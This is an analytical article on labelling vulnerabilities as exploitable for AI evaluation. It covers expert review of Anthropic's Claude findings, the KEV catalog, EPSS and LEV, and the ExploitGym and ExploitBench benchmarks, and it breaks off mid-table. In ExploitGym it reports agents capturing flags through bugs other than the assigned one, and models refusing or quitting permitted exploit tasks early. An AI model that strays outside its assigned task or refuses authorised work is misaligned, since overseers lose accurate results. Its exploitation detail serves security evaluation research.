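The largest current record of experts checking an AI system's security findings comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. It has engaged six outside security firms to check the results. According to the program's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026, last updated November 2), a firm reproduces each issue it receives, decides whether the bug is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the program records Claude's severity rating before any outside review, so the firms can't have influenced that rating. Anthropic does not state in its description of the process whether the firms see Claude's rating before choosing their own.

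Anthropic has published results at three points in 2026, each covering a different set of findings:

| Date | Findings reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 198 reports | Same severity as Claude in 89%, within one level in 98% |
| May 22 | 1,752 that Claude rated high or critical | 90.6% valid; 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| November 2 | 6,376 of any severity, out of 37,966 candidates | 94.2% valid |

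The April figures come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic was then sending reviewers its highest-severity findings, so most of the 198 were presumably rated high or critical, and kappa may have been much lower than the 89% suggests. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the result "impressive, but incomplete" because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms the model's unfiltered output contained.

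Reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings less often in the larger sample reported in Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, they found 1,587 valid but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical. That is 69% of the valid findings, so the model and the reviewers can't have agreed on the exact severity of more than 69% of them. Anthropic took this into account when it estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings the model had rated high or critical by then would be confirmed at that severity.

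By November the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and had confirmed 6,009 of those 6,376 findings. The sample was chosen partly for severity, so it can give a biased estimate for the rest. Anthropic's count of valid findings also includes duplicates of bugs that others had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code isn't normally reachable.

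A valid finding is a real bug, but it may not be exploitable. Carlini and colleagues describe two bugs that count as valid. One, in the video library FFmpeg, lets an attacker write a few bytes past a heap block, and they believe it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The other is in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart on a shared computer. It lets a malicious virtual machine write outside its bounds into the host's memory, which makes it easy to crash the host, but Mythos Preview couldn't produce a functional exploit.

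Validity is a fairly easy test for memory-safety bugs, because a sanitizer can confirm the bad access. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported to Firefox proved real. A 94% valid rate is therefore compatible with almost any share of exploitable bugs.

Severity ratings come closer to an exploitability judgment, and here the dashboard provides enough detail to calculate kappa. It compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings:

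| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Claude's and the firms' ratings match exactly in 88.0% of cases and are within one level in 97.9%. Chance agreement would be about 46%, so kappa is 0.78, twice the value in the hypothetical example. The agreement therefore doesn't come only from both sides rating nearly everything high. It is weakest at the top of the scale, where the firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%). Claude gave the higher rating in three quarters of all disagreements.

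In this table, the firms rated 96% of Claude's high and critical findings as high or critical, compared with 62.4% in May. The increase isn't good evidence that the model improved, because the table covers only findings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of those it has reported or plans to report. The program gives priority to high and critical findings, and those that a firm rejected or downgraded were probably less likely to be listed.

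Even perfect agreement on severity would not establish whether a crash is exploitable. The dashboard lists a flaw in the web server Jetty as high severity, although the flaw only lets an attacker exhaust the server's memory.

### What maintainers knew

Maintainers have agreed with Claude much less often than the firms have. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, examined the 27 published advisories that had CVE numbers as of May 22. Echo compared the model's ratings with those from independent CVSS scoring and the affected maintainers.

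| Severity | Mythos Preview | Independent scorers and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed in 14 of the 27 cases. The model's rating was too high in 13 of them and too low in one, a flaw in the command-line tool jq. Agreement on the other 13 cases gives a kappa of about 0.16, although with so few cases the true value could be quite different.

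Two of the downgrades reflect the maintainers' knowledge of what access an attacker would need. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 (low) because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows they knew about. Mythos Preview also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical, while an outside firm rated it high and MinIO settled on medium. That attack requires the credential of the system's most powerful account and only lets the attacker read data. Neither flaw involves memory safety, but the access required also matters for memory corruption. A heap overflow that only an administrator can trigger is much less useful to an attacker than one that any visitor can trigger, and the source code may not make clear who can trigger a given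 overflow.

The gap persisted as more ratings came in. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) analyzed the ledger for VulnCheck about five months into the program. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

According to Anthropic, projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. The firms take these rules into account, so their ratings tend to be lower than Claude's. Under Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. This is sensible for reporting bugs, since the maintainer has to fix them, but the maintainer's rating may still be wrong as an exploitability label. A project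 may rate a bug low because few people use the affected feature, even if an attacker could take over every machine running it.

Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of disagreement they are looking at. In an earlier analysis, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) objected that the ledger has up to three severity ratings per finding but no CVSS metrics or other basis for them. The model, the firms and the maintainers may all have used different methods. If a maintainer lowers a rating from critical to medium, the reason may be that the attacker needs to log in first, that the overflow is shorter than the model reported, or that the project reserves "critical" for something worse. Only the second reason is about the memory corruption itself.

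Garrity also questioned Anthropic's rate of valid findings, because the ledger then had 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. Those counts are weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic treats duplicates as valid by definition and also withdraws an entry when someone edits its details and creates a replacement. The curl result is more direct evidence, since only one of the five findings held up as a vulnerability. But we can't infer much about Anthropic's other findings from five in one of the most heavily tested programs in the world.

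### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Reviewers who learned the same rules of thumb will make the same mistakes. A panel that saw only the first reports of the six kernel bugs that Lin's team later exploited would probably have agreed that the bugs were harmless.

Kappa measures agreement between reviewers, so it can't detect errors they share. Suppose a test set has 40 stray writes and 60 stray reads, and 10 of the reads are exploitable. Two reviewers judge every write correctly but label every read as not exploitable. They agree on all 100 crashes, so kappa is 1, but 10 of their labels are wrong. An AI system that judged every crash correctly would score 90% against those labels.

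Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each err independently on 20% of crashes, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they all err on the same crashes, the vote is still wrong on 20%. Statistical models that combine several raters' labels also require an assumption about how much the raters' errors overlap.

A reviewer who has seen the model's answer can also repeat its mistakes because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure or verdict one has already seen. Vulnerability scoring provides some indirect evidence of this. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the odds that an organization and the NVD disagreed were about eight times as high when the organization had scored first as when the NVD had. Organizations that score second may be anchoring on the NVD's answer or copying it. The CVEs that the NVD scored first may also have been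 easier to agree on.

Anthropic's outside firms mostly confirmed Claude's ratings, while the maintainers often lowered them. Anchoring could explain part of this difference, as could the maintainers' better knowledge of their own software or differences between the findings each group rated. The published ratings aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The effect on a benchmark could be large. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each judge 100 crashes and get 70 right. Reviewers see only A's answers while they set the labels. Working alone, they would have caught all 30 of A's mistakes, but they accept 15 of them, so A scores 85%. B was right on 10 of those 15 crashes and wrong on the other 5. The incorrect labels reverse those results, so B loses 10 points and gains 5. It scores 65%, 20 points below A, although the two systems are equally accurate.

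Other disagreements come from different threat models, or assumptions about who the attacker is and what they can already do. Two reviewers of the 2022 kernel overflow could disagree simply because one has an ordinary Ubuntu user in mind and the other an ordinary Android app. A vote would produce a label that isn't tied to either system, so they should record two labels, each with the build and attacker it applies to.

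### What independent, blinded review would add

In an independent, blinded review, at least two people judge each crash without seeing the model's answer or each other's. They receive the crash, the exact build, the source code and a description of the attacker. They answer a specific question, such as whether that attacker could run code, and record their verdict, their reasons and the time they spent. How often their first verdicts agree shows how clear the question is, which can't be learned from agreement reached through discussion.

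Blinding would also let Anthropic measure anchoring. Suppose it randomly divided 400 findings between two groups of reviewers and showed only one group Claude's ratings. If that group agreed with Claude on 89% of its 200 findings and the blinded group on 75%, the 14-point difference would estimate the effect of seeing the rating, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Since reviewers are scarce, blinding a sample this size would be much more practical than blinding the whole program.

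Independent reviewers can still share a blind spot. An organizer could test for one by including crashes that look harmless but already have working exploits, such as the first reports of Lin's six kernel bugs. The reviewers would have to be unfamiliar with those cases. If most of them dismissed these crashes, their "not exploitable" verdicts on similar crashes would deserve little weight, however closely they agreed.

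Blinding reviewers to the model's analysis may hide something they missed, such as another route to the faulty code. Reviewers could therefore give a verdict first, then read the analysis and revise the verdict if they wish, with both versions recorded. If a reviewer changes a verdict and cites the new route, someone else can check that the route exists. If a reviewer moves toward the model's answer without citing a new fact, anchoring is the more likely explanation, and the first verdict is probably the better label.

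## Records of exploitation in the wild as labels

An attack's success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the bug, whereas reviewers may defer to a model or to each other. If criminals have taken over machines through a bug, someone had a working exploit for it. Researchers therefore use records of real attacks as labels, most often the KEV catalog. They mark a bug exploitable if it has an entry and, more questionably, unexploitable if it doesn't.

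### How a bug gets into the KEV catalog

CISA created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2021 to tell US federal agencies which flaws to fix first. It had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to the security company Cyble, and 1,814 on December 5, 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry. The flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there must be a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. If the vendor no longer supports the product, the remedy can be removing it from the network.

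CISA states that exploitability is not a condition. A public proof of concept, scanning or security research doesn't qualify a flaw, but a failed attack can. CISA counts attempts in which the attacker's code didn't run because the target wasn't vulnerable, and attacks on honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract intruders).

An entry in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog proves slightly less than a working exploit does, because failed attempts could in principle meet CISA's definition of exploitation. For example, attackers might send a broken, AI-written exploit to thousands of servers. Entries based only on failed attempts are probably rare. The catalog also includes denial-of-service flaws such as CVE-2024-3393, which lets an attacker reboot a Palo Alto Networks firewall with a malicious packet. A researcher who wants labels for code execution would have to remove entries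 like this one.

According to SC Magazine, CISA gets its evidence from researchers, vendors, partners and paid threat-intelligence services that supply honeypot detections and malware sightings. CISA adds a flaw to its catalog within 24 hours of receiving evidence. Outsiders can't always check that evidence, because some entries have no public report of an attack, as SecurityWeek noted. CISA told SecurityWeek that attackers had exploited every flaw in the catalog.

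An entry names the product, briefly describes the flaw, gives the date CISA added it and a deadline, and shows whether ransomware gangs are known to use it. A new column marks flaws for which agencies must also check for signs of a break-in (Rosendahl, 2026, *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*). The entry doesn't include the exploit, the build it worked on, the mitigations it defeated or the access the attacker started with. It also doesn't show whether the attackers needed a second bug, as they often do to escape a browser's sandbox. To learn anything about how attackers used the 2022 kernel overflow, a researcher would need Mandiant's account of the campaign.

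On June 10, 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced the directive that created the catalog. It bases patching deadlines on four facts: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The shortest deadline is three days, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026).

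CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE. A dataset builder can therefore download a "no" under KEV status for nearly all of this year's CVEs. Each "no" means only that the CVE isn't on the KEV list, although it may look like the result of an investigation.

### Four counts of exploited flaws

Several companies keep their own lists, and these differ greatly in size.

| Record | What it counts | Number in 2026 |
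|---|---|---|
| CISA's KEV catalog | Flaws added, of any age | 146, January to June |
| Flashpoint | Flaws under attack | 239, January to June |
| VulnCheck | Flaws added, of any age | 495, January to June |
| Google | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 141, January to August |

The figure for CISA is the sum of the monthly counts in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Flashpoint compares its own 239 with 82 for CISA, so it presumably counted just some of CISA's additions. There was also a gap between CISA and VulnCheck in 2025, when VulnCheck added 884 flaws and CISA added 245.

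These totals don't show how much the lists overlap, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) includes one direct comparison. The company runs real, vulnerable machines, which it calls canaries, on the internet and records attacks on them. It recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, of which CISA had listed only 12 (20%). Two of the flaws CISA hadn't listed were in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, where VulnCheck watched intruders steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

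CISA's catalog misses many flaws that attackers use. The 20% figure isn't an estimate of its coverage of all exploited flaws, though, because canaries detect attacks only on the software they run, and CISA may add more of the 61 later.

Google's threat intelligence group, which includes Mandiant, also tracks zero-days. It defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and warns that its count may not include every case. The label depends on timing, so a bug that attackers first use the day after the patch isn't a zero-day, although it was just as exploitable the day before.

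### From a working exploit to a listed CVE

An exploitable bug gets a positive label only after a chain of events, and some bugs drop out at each step. The numbers below are invented to show how the losses add up.

| Step | Bugs left |
|---|---|
| The bug is exploitable | 1,000 |
| Someone writes a functional exploit | 300 |
| Attackers use it | 40 |
| A sensor or an investigator detects the attack | 20 |
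| Someone ties the attack to a CVE number | 15 |
| Someone reports it and the list's keepers accept the report | 10 |

In this example, label coverage is 1%, even though the list's keepers accept nearly every report they receive.

Many working exploits, including most of those that researchers write, never appear in attacks. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) relays Cisco Talos's explanation that attackers need only enough flaws they can exploit to reach their targets, and they use the same ones against many organizations. An attacker who can already break into a company's firewall gains little from a second way in.

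Detection depends on where defenders look. A honeypot accepts connections from the internet, so it will detect attacks on servers, but not a malicious image that a victim opens on a laptop. It may also miss a kernel exploit that an intruder runs after getting in some other way. Both are common settings for memory-safety bugs, and detecting attacks there usually requires investigating the victim's machine.

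Requiring a CVE number also excludes bugs like the four library overflows that had only an issue or commit number. VulnCheck can assign CVE numbers itself, and it published the CVEs for 34 of the 495 flaws on its list. It also links the sharp rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to security companies, including Patchstack and Wordfence, that began assigning many more numbers to flaws in plugins for the website software WordPress. Part of that rise therefore reflects better numbering, and attackers may have been exploiting similar plugins all along.

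Reporting is uneven too. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one of the 495 flaws. Patchstack was first for 70, Wordfence for 20 and CISA for 19. Patchstack and Wordfence specialize in WordPress and together supplied 18% of the first reports, but no comparable group of companies watches for attacks on image libraries.

Even when a bug gets through every step, the label can come late. VulnCheck's data show how long after a CVE's publication the first evidence of exploitation appeared:

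| Delay | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day, or before publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years | 93 | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

A dataset that allowed one year for evidence of exploitation to appear would have labeled 148 of these 495 flaws (30%) unexploited. The delay can be much longer. In 2025, CISA added a Microsoft Excel flaw with a 2007 CVE number to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog.

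### Which bugs attackers choose

Attackers prefer bugs that are easy to reach and can be exploited reliably, so missing labels do more damage than they would if attackers chose exploitable bugs at random. A login bypass usually gives the same result on every machine with the flaw, while an exploit for memory corruption may need to defeat randomized addresses, may work on only some builds and may crash the target, which can alert its owner. Rapid7 found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no user action, up from 53% a year earlier. The overflow in the image viewer would be in the smaller group that does, because a victim has to open a file.

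Heaton (2026), in *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk*, analyzed 400,837 public vulnerabilities and compared two products. The Linux kernel had 15,006, of which 33 (0.2%) showed any evidence of exploitation. FortiOS, the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls, had 284, and attackers had exploited 24 (8%). Heaton attributes the difference partly to close scrutiny of the kernel, which produces many reports, and partly to the fact that many kernel flaws are useful only to an attacker who is already on the machine.

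The 0.2% is a poor estimate of the share of kernel flaws that are exploitable. Lin's team used one general technique to gain higher privileges through 16 of 24 known kernel vulnerabilities. They didn't choose the 24 at random, so two thirds isn't a reliable estimate either, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The share of memory-safety bugs varies from list to list. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of VulnCheck's additions in the first half of 2026. Most of these systems are written in memory-safe languages, so memory-safety bugs probably made up well under two thirds of the additions. CISA's catalog has more entries for operating systems and browsers. When MITRE ranked the weaknesses behind its entries in 2023, the top three were use of freed memory, heap overflows and out-of-bounds writes. According to DIGIT,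 Cyble found that out-of-bounds writes were among the most prominent weaknesses in the 2025 additions, along with two kinds of web flaw.

Attackers do use memory corruption when the target is worth the effort. But a test set of crashes can use only part of either list, and that part is skewed toward browsers, phones and Windows. An AI system could do well on those cases and still judge crashes in an image library poorly.

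### Exploitation rates in 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of published vulnerabilities, and several groups have checked whether exploitation has grown as fast. Rosendahl found that by the end of September, published CVEs were up 105% from a year earlier, while additions to CISA's KEV catalog were up only 37%. Cisco Talos had put the growth in KEV additions at 13% at midyear, and KBY Technologies put it at 45% by November 27. The gap between CVE and KEV growth therefore depends on the measurement date. Attacks may have increased during the autumn, or CISA may have received evidence of earlier attacks.

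*There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft's September release had 975 vulnerability advisories, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Three of the 975 covered vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. The October release had 1,415 advisories, one of them for an exploited vulnerability, but the exploitation count dates from the day of the release, so it can't include attacks that began after the patches came out.

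Dontje concludes that the vast majority of bugs discovered by AI are not exploited in practice. That is probably true so far, but these figures alone can't show it because they include vulnerabilities that people found. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other reasons for the growth in CVEs, such as organizations clearing their backlogs and GitHub publishing more advisories.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 CVEs credited to AI-assisted discovery. The company considers this close to the 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and sees no sign that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to be exploited.

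The two percentages measure different things, though. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list, whatever their age, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. The 1.3% is the exploited share of a single group, the AI-discovered CVEs, most of which are presumably recent. At least 148 of the 495 additions had been public for more than a year. Without them, the general rate falls to about 1.0%, and the rate for CVEs published in those six months may be even lower. AI-discovered flaws may therefore have been exploited slightly more often than other new ones, but with only 14 cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

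Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reaches the less reassuring conclusion that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in those eight months exceeded the 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that already had patches, and thinks they may be using AI to analyze those patches.

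Google also found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely than others to allow remote code execution (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). This finding is about what an attacker could do with the flaws, so it is compatible with VulnCheck's result, which is about which flaws attackers have used.

The low rates help a company decide what to patch first, since they suggest that most of the new vulnerabilities can wait, but they don't show that most are unexploitable. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities are exploitable every month, and that attackers need only three new ones a month. If the number of advisories rises from 100 to 975 a month, the share that attackers exploit falls from 3% to about 0.3%, even though the exploitable share is still 30%.

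### Forecasting attacks with EPSS

Because attack records come late, defenders also use forecasts such as EPSS, which FIRST updates daily. EPSS is a statistical model trained on attacks that its data partners detected. Its inputs include the vendor, the CVE's age and whether exploit code is public.

EPSS estimates the probability that someone will observe an attack within 30 days, so it doesn't account for attacks that go unobserved. If the partners' sensors rarely detect attacks on image viewers, the model will learn to give image viewers low scores, and those scores can accurately forecast what the sensors will detect. EPSS therefore has many of the same gaps as the records it is trained on.

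In May 2025, Peter Mell of NIST and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed a way to estimate whether attackers have already exploited a flaw, in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*. Their metric, LEV, combines a CVE's past EPSS scores:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁w₁) × (1 − p₂w₂) × … × (1 − pₙwₙ)

p₁ is the EPSS score at the start of the first 30-day window, p₂ the score at the start of the second, and so on. Each w is the fraction of its window that has passed, which is 1 for every window except perhaps the last. Each bracket is the chance that nobody observed exploitation in that window, so their product is the chance that nobody observed it in any window.

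If a CVE has an EPSS score of 2% at the start of each of 12 monthly windows, its LEV is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. A CVE can therefore have a fair chance of having been exploited during the year even if its EPSS score was low every month.

Mell and Spring also use LEV to estimate how complete a KEV list is. Adding up the LEV values of all CVEs gives the expected number that attackers have exploited. If the values for 50,000 CVEs add up to 2,500 and a list contains 500 of those CVEs, the list covers at most 20% of the exploited ones, because Mell and Spring treat LEV as a lower bound. This could help researchers estimate how many exploited bugs a list is missing, but the list would cover an even smaller share of exploitable bugs.

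The estimate also assumes that the windows are independent, which they may not be. Suppose that one in ten of these 2% CVEs has a 20% chance of being exploited each month, and the other nine are never exploited. The average monthly chance is still 2%, but the share exploited after 12 months is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹²), or about 9%. That is less than half of what the formula gives, so LEV isn't a lower bound in this case.

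Small errors also add up. If LEV were one percentage point too high for each of 400,000 CVEs, the expected number of exploited flaws would be 4,000 too high, which is more than twice the size of CISA's catalog. Mell and Spring acknowledge that they don't know LEV's margin of error and would need attack data from industry to measure it.

### Why a forecast should not serve as a label

Turning EPSS scores into labels requires a threshold, which produces errors even if the forecasts are accurate. Suppose 1,000 CVEs each have a score of 3%. If the forecasts are accurate, about 30 of them will be exploited within 30 days. A threshold of 10% gives all 1,000 a negative label, so about 30 labels are wrong even as predictions of attacks. Far more could be wrong about exploitability. LEV has the same problem, because it estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw, such as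 22%, rather than recording whether they did.

EPSS scores can also change while the bug stays the same. They usually rise after someone publishes exploit code, so the label for a crash could change from "not exploitable" to "exploitable" within days. A researcher who combined EPSS with a collection of public exploits would count some evidence twice.

An evaluator who used EPSS for labels would also measure how closely an AI system agrees with a model that never analyzes the crash. If attackers ignore the software, a correct answer of "exploitable" could count as a false alarm indefinitely.

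## Exploits built on purpose to settle the question

Researchers can find out whether a crash is exploitable without waiting for attackers. They can set up the vulnerable program, have a person or an AI agent try to exploit it, and check automatically whether the attempt worked. Such trials used to be limited to small sets of bugs because they required experts' time. AI agents have now tried to exploit hundreds of bugs under the same conditions, many of them in software that attackers and bounty hunters mostly ignore.

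### The conditions behind the label

A positive label from such a trial means that this solver exploited the bug on this build, within this budget, with these mitigations on. The solver and the budget hardly matter once an exploit works, because other people can run it again, but they matter a great deal when the attempt fails. Suppose an AI agent spends two hours on the heap overflow in the image viewer, with randomized memory addresses on, and fails to exploit it. If someone publishes an exploit the next day, the label "not exploitable" will turn out to have been wrong all along, while "not exploited by this agent in two hours with randomized addresses" will still be true.

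Two Google bounty programs produce positive labels with most of these conditions attached: kernelCTF for the Linux kernel and v8CTF for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Lee and Brumley, v8CTF pays $10,000 for the first valid exploit for each bug and deployed version of V8, even if the bug is already public. The exploit must retrieve a flag, a secret value, from Google's own servers, so the evidence doesn't depend on the researcher's own report. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) treats kernelCTF entries as known to be exploitable because each one comes with a working exploit, a write-up and the exact kernel it targets.

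As with other exploit collections, a bug's absence doesn't show that it is unexploitable. But the bugs with proven exploits can also be used to test a solver. If an AI agent exploits only 20 of 100 kernelCTF bugs under the original conditions, its failures on other kernel bugs are weak evidence that those bugs are unexploitable.

### ExploitGym's flag and judge

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, is a benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities: 520 from 161 open-source projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and a proof of concept that triggers it, but by default it does not receive the fix. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the open-source programs without sanitizers, which would have blocked exploitation.

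Each target contains a flag, newly generated for the run, that the agent can reach only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A crash or the agent's own claim of success therefore doesn't count as an exploit.

The flag proves that the agent ran unauthorized code, but not that it used the assigned bug. In the two-hour runs, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 counted as exploits of the assigned bug. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. When a flag didn't count, the agent had usually found a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned bug. Less often, it had decided that the assigned bug was unexploitable and looked for another. A dataset builder who relied only on Mythos Preview's flags would have labeled 69 bugs (31% of the 226) exploitable based on exploits of different bugs.

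An AI judge separates these cases by reading the record of each run that captured a flag. Wang and colleagues tested two judges, one based on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6, against human labels. Two team members independently reviewed 59 runs and dropped one that neither could decide. The exploit used the intended bug in 30 of the remaining 58 runs and a different bug in 28. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the human label on all 58. The Claude judge agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two, which exploited unrelated bugs, as exploits of the intended bug.

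Those two errors matter because Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials, and only the Claude judge scored them. For most other models, both judges scored each of the 313 flag captures, and people settled the 19 disagreements. If the Claude judge also accepted 2 in 28 of Mythos Preview's unrelated exploits, about 5 of the 157 successes should not count. The audit covered so few cases that the number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 20.

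### How many failures were wrong

Mythos Preview's two-hour run was the best of the seven, and it left 741 bugs unexploited. Across all of the experiments, including some with a six-hour limit, agents exploited 239 bugs. At least 82 of the 741 failures (11%) were therefore exploitable. The same calculation for other models gives these minimum error rates for a rule that labels every failure "not exploitable":

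| Two-hour run | Bugs not exploited | Exploited in another run | Share wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 741 | 82 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 778 | 119 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 891 | 232 | 26% |

Of the 82 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited, other models exploited 33 within the same two hours. Only the six-hour runs, which Wang and colleagues gave to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, produced exploits for the other 49. Opus 4.6 leveled off at about 15 exploits after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well after two hours. Someone who had tested only Opus 4.6 might have concluded from its plateau that no exploitable bugs were left.

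Nobody knows how many of the 659 bugs that no run exploited are harmless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible, and most have no reference exploit to show that they can be done. Each result in the main runs also comes from a single attempt. The two-hour budget is hard to compare between models, because an agent can do more in that time on a fast service than on a slow one. Lee and Brumley put the difference in the number of turns at about eightfold, so they limit turns rather than hours in their own benchmark.

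Some failed attempts involved little effort. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging the bug unexploitable, and Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 of its 120 minutes. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before the agent had taken any action. Recording only "success" or "failure" would mix these cases with attempts in which an agent worked for the full two hours. A dataset should record why each attempt ended and leave out refusals and blocked runs.

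In V8, agents did better on bugs reported by people than on bugs found by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the higher severity of the human-reported bugs. The success rate on both kinds of bug combined is a poor estimate of the share of fuzzer crashes that are exploitable.

### The same bugs with mitigations on

ExploitGym's main runs had standard mitigations turned off. Wang and colleagues then repeated each successful task with them on. All the repeat runs used randomized addresses. Ordinary programs also had stack canaries, and V8 also had its heap sandbox, which keeps a corrupted JavaScript object from giving access to the rest of the process's memory. The kernel runs also restricted the creation of new namespaces, because the ability to create them had let ordinary users reach the 2022 kernel overflow.

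| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

With mitigations on, Mythos Preview still exploited 45 of the 157 bugs it had exploited with them off. Each of the other 112 bugs needs two labels, "exploitable with mitigations off" and "not exploited by Mythos Preview with mitigations on". The second label is provisional, like any label based on a failed attempt. An AI system judging one of these crashes has to be told which configuration the question is about. If an evaluator asks about software as people normally run it but scores the answers against the first label, a system that correctly accounts for the mitigations will lose points.

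One of the V8 bugs shows how much a bug's exploitability label can change. In October 2025, ClusterFuzz reported a five-line script that crashed V8, but only in a debug build, which contains extra internal checks for developers. On a release build, the kind that users run, the script caused only an ordinary JavaScript error, so many analysts would have set the report aside.

GPT-5.4, whose training data predate the report, confirmed that the script did no damage on the release build. It then worked out which assumption in V8 was wrong and found a different input that made the release build read past the end of an object. It built on this to gain wider access to memory, run code and capture the flag. When Wang and colleagues turned the mitigations back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code.

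| Build and input | Mitigations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debug build, original script | Not relevant | An internal check fails |
| Release build, original script | Off | Ordinary JavaScript error |
| Release build, new input | Off | GPT-5.4 runs code |
| Release build | On | GPT-5.4 doesn't succeed |

All four results are correct, but a dataset with a single field for exploitability could record only one of them. The third shows that debug-only crashes are not inherently harmless. It doesn't show that an attacker could take over a current copy of Chrome, because the test ran V8 outside the browser with major defenses off.

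The positives for ordinary programs have a similar limit. Many of the targets are fuzzing harnesses, which are small test programs that pass input to a library. An exploit for a harness proves what the bug allows in that harness, but a real application may call the library differently or never pass it input from an attacker.

### Sixteen capabilities in place of yes or no

ExploitBench, the V8 benchmark by Lee and Brumley, groups its 16 capabilities into five tiers. The agent works with mitigations on and receives the fix but no proof of concept, the reverse of ExploitGym's defaults. This table splits the top tier in two. For each tier, it counts the bugs on which a model demonstrated at least one capability in the best of three attempts with the standard setup.

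| What the agent achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
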